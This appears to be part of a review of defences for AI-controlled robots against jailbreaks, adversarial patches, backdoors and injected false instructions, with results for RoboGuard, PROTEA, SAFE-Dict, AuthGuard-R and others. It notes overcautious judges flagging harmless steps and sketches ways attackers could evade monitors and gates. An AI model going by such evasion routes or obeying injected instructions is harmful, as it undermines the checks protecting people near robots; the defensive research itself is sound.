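A defence can clean up the input (a request or camera image), change or monitor the model, check the plan, or limit the robot's movement. A check on the plan might stop a jailbroken planner from making a robot block a fire exit, but it would miss a printed patch that freezes a learned policy, because the patch leaves the plan unchanged.

A defence that works against existing attacks may also fail once an attacker designs an attack to evade it. PercepGuard detected most of the ordinary umbrella attacks on a drone's tracker but very few of those designed to evade it. Tests against attackers who don't know about the defence therefore show its best-case performance.

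### Finding a patch and covering it

The obvious defense against an adversarial patch is to find it in the image and cover it before the model uses the image. This is difficult with newer patches that resemble ordinary pictures, because the robot would have to tell them apart from harmless posters.

A program can look for the patch's effect instead of its appearance. BYOVLA does something similar for visual clutter. It finds parts of the image that strongly affect the VLA model's output but have nothing to do with the task, and has other models paint over them. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared BYOVLA with its own defence on six kinds of camera problem. BYOVLA raised π0's success rate with dead pixels from 20.8% to 43.1%, but lowered it for two of the other problems, and the average gain was only 4 points. It also took roughly nine minutes of computing per task instead of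 11 seconds.

None of the six problems tested was a patch, so BYOVLA might do better against a patch, but the delay would remain. The tests also did not include an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could put the pattern on the object the robot has to pick up, as Tex3D does, and covering the pattern would then hide the object too.

### Training the model on disturbances

RobustVLA, the defence that Guo and colleagues propose, uses adversarial training. During training, a program looks for disturbances that cause large errors, and the model learns to output the right movement despite them. The model minimises

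L = L_normal + L_out + L_in

- L_normal is the error on undisturbed demonstrations.
- L_out is the error after the program has shifted the demonstrated movements by the small amount that hurts most.
- L_in is the error when the program disturbs the images or instruction but the correct movement stays the same.

There are many ways to disturb an input, so at each step the program picks the one with the highest value of

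rᵢ + α √(log n / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is how much disturbance i increases the error, n is the number of steps so far, nᵢ is how many times the program has picked that disturbance, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term brings the program back to disturbances it has rarely tried.

The table shows how often π0 completed its simulated tasks before and after this training.

| Disturbance | Ordinary π0 | With RobustVLA |
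|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| Constant error in every movement | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| Outside force | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| Ambiguous or distracting instructions | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Average of all 17 disturbances | 62.6% | 76.6% |

The training barely reduced normal performance. When a real robot arm had to pick up a bowl under disturbance, it raised the success rate from 37.5% to 92.5% for a model that had learned from 25 demonstrations. But the gains were largest for faulty cameras and smallest for distracting instructions, the disturbance in the table most like an attack.

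The training included pixel changes computed to cause errors, but these altered each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. A patch alters far fewer pixels but can change each one by any amount, so resistance to the small changes is little evidence of resistance to patches. The main experiments by Guo and colleagues did not test an optimised patch or an attacker who knew about the training.

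### Monitoring dangerous concepts inside the model

A monitor can also check the model's internal signals before the robot acts on them. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a dictionary of concepts such as "bowl", "knife" and "gasoline". For each concept, a language model wrote sample instructions and assigned a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The researchers gave the instructions to the robot's model, recorded the list of numbers from its last layer for each one, and calculated the main direction in which those lists varied.

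While the robot works, the monitor describes the current list as a mixture of a few of these directions, with strengths zᵢ. It then calculates

s = Σ wᵢ |zᵢ|

If s exceeds 0.85, the monitor cuts the eight riskiest strengths by 60% and lets the robot continue. Suppose, with invented figures, that an instruction to put gasoline on a stove gives "gasoline" a strength of 0.9 and a harmfulness of 0.9, and "stove" a strength of 0.5 and a harmfulness of 0.3. Multiplying each strength by its harmfulness and adding the results gives an s of 0.96, so the monitor cuts both strengths by 60%, which lowers s to about 0.38.

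Wen and colleagues find the directions in a slightly odd way. Every sample instruction for "gasoline" mentions gasoline, so the differences between the instructions should mostly reflect their other content. However, the researchers report that suppressing one concept mainly affected tasks involving that hazard, which suggests the directions capture something relevant.

| Test | Model | Attack success, no defence | With the best alternative tested | With SAFE-Dict |
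|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly dangerous instructions | OpenVLA | 84.7% | 41.2% | 7.8% |
| Openly dangerous instructions | π0.5 | 86.3% | 44.5% | 9.1% |
| BadRobot jailbreaks | Llama-3.2-Vision | 73.8% | 63.6% | 6.3% |
| BadRobot jailbreaks | Qwen2-VL | 29.5% | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| RoboPAIR jailbreaks | LLaVA | 50.3% | 20.3% | 19.5% |

Wen and colleagues claim their method cuts attack success by over 70%, but against RoboPAIR it cut success by only 61%, and an earlier method did almost as well. OpenVLA's and π0.5's success on ordinary tasks fell by less than three points. In a separate test of longer household tasks, success fell from 66.5% to 59.2%, while a safety prompt reduced it to 29.8%. The drop might be larger for a kitchen robot, which often has good reason to handle knives.

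The monitor can detect only hazards in its dictionary. With a dictionary built from the same set of tasks, 10.9% of dangerous instructions still succeeded, compared with 27.6% when the dictionary came from a different set. The monitor does not address perception failures, so it does not defend against patches that merely make an arm miss. The main tests did not include an attacker who knew of the monitor. Someone with white-box access could compute an input that causes the harmful movement while keeping s below 0.85.

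### Checking each step against what came before

As Blindfold showed, a harmful plan can consist entirely of harmless-looking steps. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot that is supposed to serve coffee puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away. Throwing away a box is normally fine, so a check that considers only that step would miss that the robot is also throwing away the medicine.

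PROTEA, from the group that planted the MuTRAP backdoor, keeps a running description of the scene:

1. It removes objects that are irrelevant to the plan from the description.
2. A language model acting as judge receives the next action, the current scene and the earlier actions, and decides whether the action is malicious.
3. If it is not, a second call to a language model updates the scene, for example by recording that the medicine is now in the box.
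4. If the judge finds a malicious action, the robot stops.

By the time the plan reaches the bin, the judge has a description of a box with medicine in it.

To test this, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a list of 91 they had written. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with giving a judge the whole plan at once.

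| Judge | Harmful plans detected, whole plan | Alarms that were correct, whole plan | Harmful plans detected, PROTEA | Alarms that were correct, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these judges, checking step by step caused more false alarms without detecting more harmful plans. It helped three other judges, which had missed between 21% and 49% of harmful plans when they judged the whole plan at once. The best method therefore depends on the judge. Shiqi Zhang, one of PROTEA's developers, told Popular Science that it is "reasonably accurate", which overstates the accuracy of the version with Grok.

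The share of correct alarms is not a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless plans that set off an alarm. The two are related by

F = R · (1 − P)/P · M/H

where F is the false-alarm rate, R is the detection rate, P is the share of alarms that were correct, and M and H are the numbers of malicious and harmless plans. If the two numbers were equal, Grok's false-alarm rate would be about 7% for whole plans and 43% for PROTEA. In a home where one plan in 1,000 is malicious, the owner would get about 73 false alarms for each real attack with the first method and about 427 with the second.

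Altaweel and colleagues blame overcautious judges, which flagged harmless steps such as walking towards a bin or turning on a second light. The number of checks probably matters too. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless steps, a plan with 20 steps has about a 46% chance of being stopped. Some of the errors are debatable. For example, the researchers count an alarm about throwing away clean towels as false, although they treat throwing away a remote control as harmful.

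The PROTEA paper did not test an attacker who knew of the defence. Such an attacker might split the harm between two requests, asking for the medicine to go in the box today and for the box to go in the bin tomorrow. PROTEA starts a new record of actions for each plan, and if it treats the medicine as irrelevant to the second plan, it would remove the medicine from the scene description.

### Turning safety rules into formal constraints

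A language model that judges plans can make mistakes about both the rules and the plan. RoboGuard, which several of RoboPAIR's developers built, uses a language model only to work out what the rules mean in a particular place. Ordinary software then checks the plan against those rules (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

The robot's designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model receives these rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of the objects and places it has found, but never the user's request, so a jailbreak cannot reach it directly. If there is a person in region 3, it might write

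φ₁ = always not goto(region 3)

This is a constraint in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. RoboGuard combines all the constraints into one:

φ_safe = φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ

A program then checks the plan action by action. If the plan satisfies φ_safe, the robot carries it out. If not, the program replaces it with behaviour that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the safety constraints, φ_safe, but not that the language model wrote the right constraints. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon, and it could leave out a constraint if it missed something this subtle.

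RoboGuard was tested in simulation with 70 harmful requests in each of three kinds of setting. Unlike most of these defences, it was also tested against attackers who knew something about it.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Hand-written template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
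| RoboPAIR, run on the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the constraints | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

Attackers who knew how RoboGuard worked succeeded about twice as often as those who didn't, but still rarely. On a real Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that RoboGuard did better in the real trials than in simulation because the simulated scenes were harder. Chance could also explain the difference, because an attack that works 2.3% of the time would fail in all 35 attempts about 44% of the time. The real trials used only attacks prepared without knowledge of RoboGuard.

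The robot completed all its safe tasks, but there were only ten different ones, and they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. A robot that has to work close to people would be a harder test of whether these rules interfere with safe tasks.

The attackers in these tests could read the map, but they attacked by rewording requests. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. If an attacker used a patch to hide a person from the robot's perception, RoboGuard might omit the constraint that protects that person. The 5.2% figure therefore doesn't apply to that attack.

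### When a safe plan serves the attacker

The hospital robot that obeys a false notice and takes medicine to the wrong nurses' station could satisfy all of RoboGuard's rules. Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. They define a plan P as a hijack if

X(P) · S(P) · (1 − A(P)) = 1

X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, S is 1 if every action in it is safe, and A is 1 if the user authorised every action. The product X × S × (1 − A) is 1 only if the plan is possible, safe and unauthorised. Stricter safety rules would not solve the problem of safe but unauthorised plans, because taking medicine to the other station would be acceptable if the operator had asked for it.

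Their defence, AuthGuard-R, starts by turning the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any numerical limits, and an expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it with a cryptographic key. After that, each action the planner proposes has to pass two gates:

- The authorisation gate is an ordinary program that compares the action with the signed mission.
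- The safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe.

The robot moves only if both gates accept.

The authorisation gate also checks where information came from. The planner can use text picked up by the camera to treat a corridor as closed, but not to change the destination. If the nurses' station really has closed, the operator has to sign a new mission, so the robot doesn't have to decide whether a notice is genuine. However, an urgent delivery may have to wait for the operator.

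Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised actions designed to be physically safe. All 11 passed the safety gate, but the authorisation gate stopped them all. Because the actions were chosen to pass the safety gate, the test confirms that such a gate can let unauthorised actions through but does not measure how often this happens. The authorisation gate also accepted seven legitimate actions, which are too few to show that it rarely rejects legitimate ones.

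They then attacked two language models by putting false instructions in text labelled as coming from sources such as a camera or microphone. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 actions.

That perfect score mainly shows that the gate works as designed, because the researchers counted an action as unauthorised if it changed a protected part of the mission, and the gate checks those same parts. In an early run, the gate wrongly let a robot return to base because the mission left out the condition that its battery had to be low. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the action.

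In half of the trials, an attacking model revised its message based on the planner's replies, but not on the gate's decisions. The paper's proofs cover a stronger attacker who controls the planner and knows the gate's rules. They show that, if the mission is correct and the gate has accurate information about the robot's state, this attacker could succeed only by forging a signature or otherwise breaking the cryptography. Chepuri and Srivastava report no experiment with this attacker, and none in a robot simulator or on a robot.

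The proofs also leave out several realistic attacks. A thief with the operator's signing key could authorise any mission. If a patch makes the robot mistake the wrong parcel for the right one, the gate will approve the delivery. A vague request also lets an attacker do a lot without exceeding the signed mission. For example, an operator who asks a robot to tidy the kitchen has to authorise it to move almost everything there.

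PROTEA, RoboGuard and AuthGuard-R check named actions, such as "pick up the bowl". A VLA model like OpenVLA outputs only numbers for each movement. If the model had the GoBA backdoor, these defenses could approve the plan "pick up the bowl" while the arm moved the attacker's box.

### Limits on movement that no model can change

A limit on speed or force applies however the attacker gained control. It does not need to know whether a movement came from a jailbreak, a patch or a backdoor. It mainly reduces the harm from a collision, which depends partly on the moving part's energy:

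E = ½ m v²

Here m is the moving mass and v is its speed. Slowing an arm from 1 metre per second to 25 centimetres per second reduces the energy to a sixteenth.

A robot can also stop when someone comes too close. The distance at which it must react is roughly

d = v_p (t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + ½ v_r t_b

where v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, t_r is the robot's reaction time, and t_b is its braking time. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, it must react when they are about 90 centimetres apart. This works only if the sensors detect the person. An attacker who knows about the limit might hide a person from the sensors, or use a false obstacle to keep the robot stopped.

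The limits also have to be outside the model's control, unlike the Go2's obstacle avoidance. A separate safety controller that the main computer cannot reprogram, or an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors directly, would keep working even if an attacker had root access.

Stopping a robot can be dangerous, for example if its arm is pressing someone against a wall. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, removing a dangerous force and returning to a marked safe position. They also warn that if the authorisation gate crashes, the robot must not carry out the planner's actions unchecked.

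Limits on movement don't account for what the robot is holding. A force of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag, produces 500 times as much pressure through a square millimetre of blade as through 5 square centimetres of smooth plastic. In Blindfold's tests, the real arm carried out harmful requests without exceeding the limits of its safe mode.

These limits would not prevent a robot from throwing away medicine or photographing a private office either. Someone nearby could press the emergency stop, but they would have no reason to if the robot were moving normally while delivering a parcel to the wrong room.
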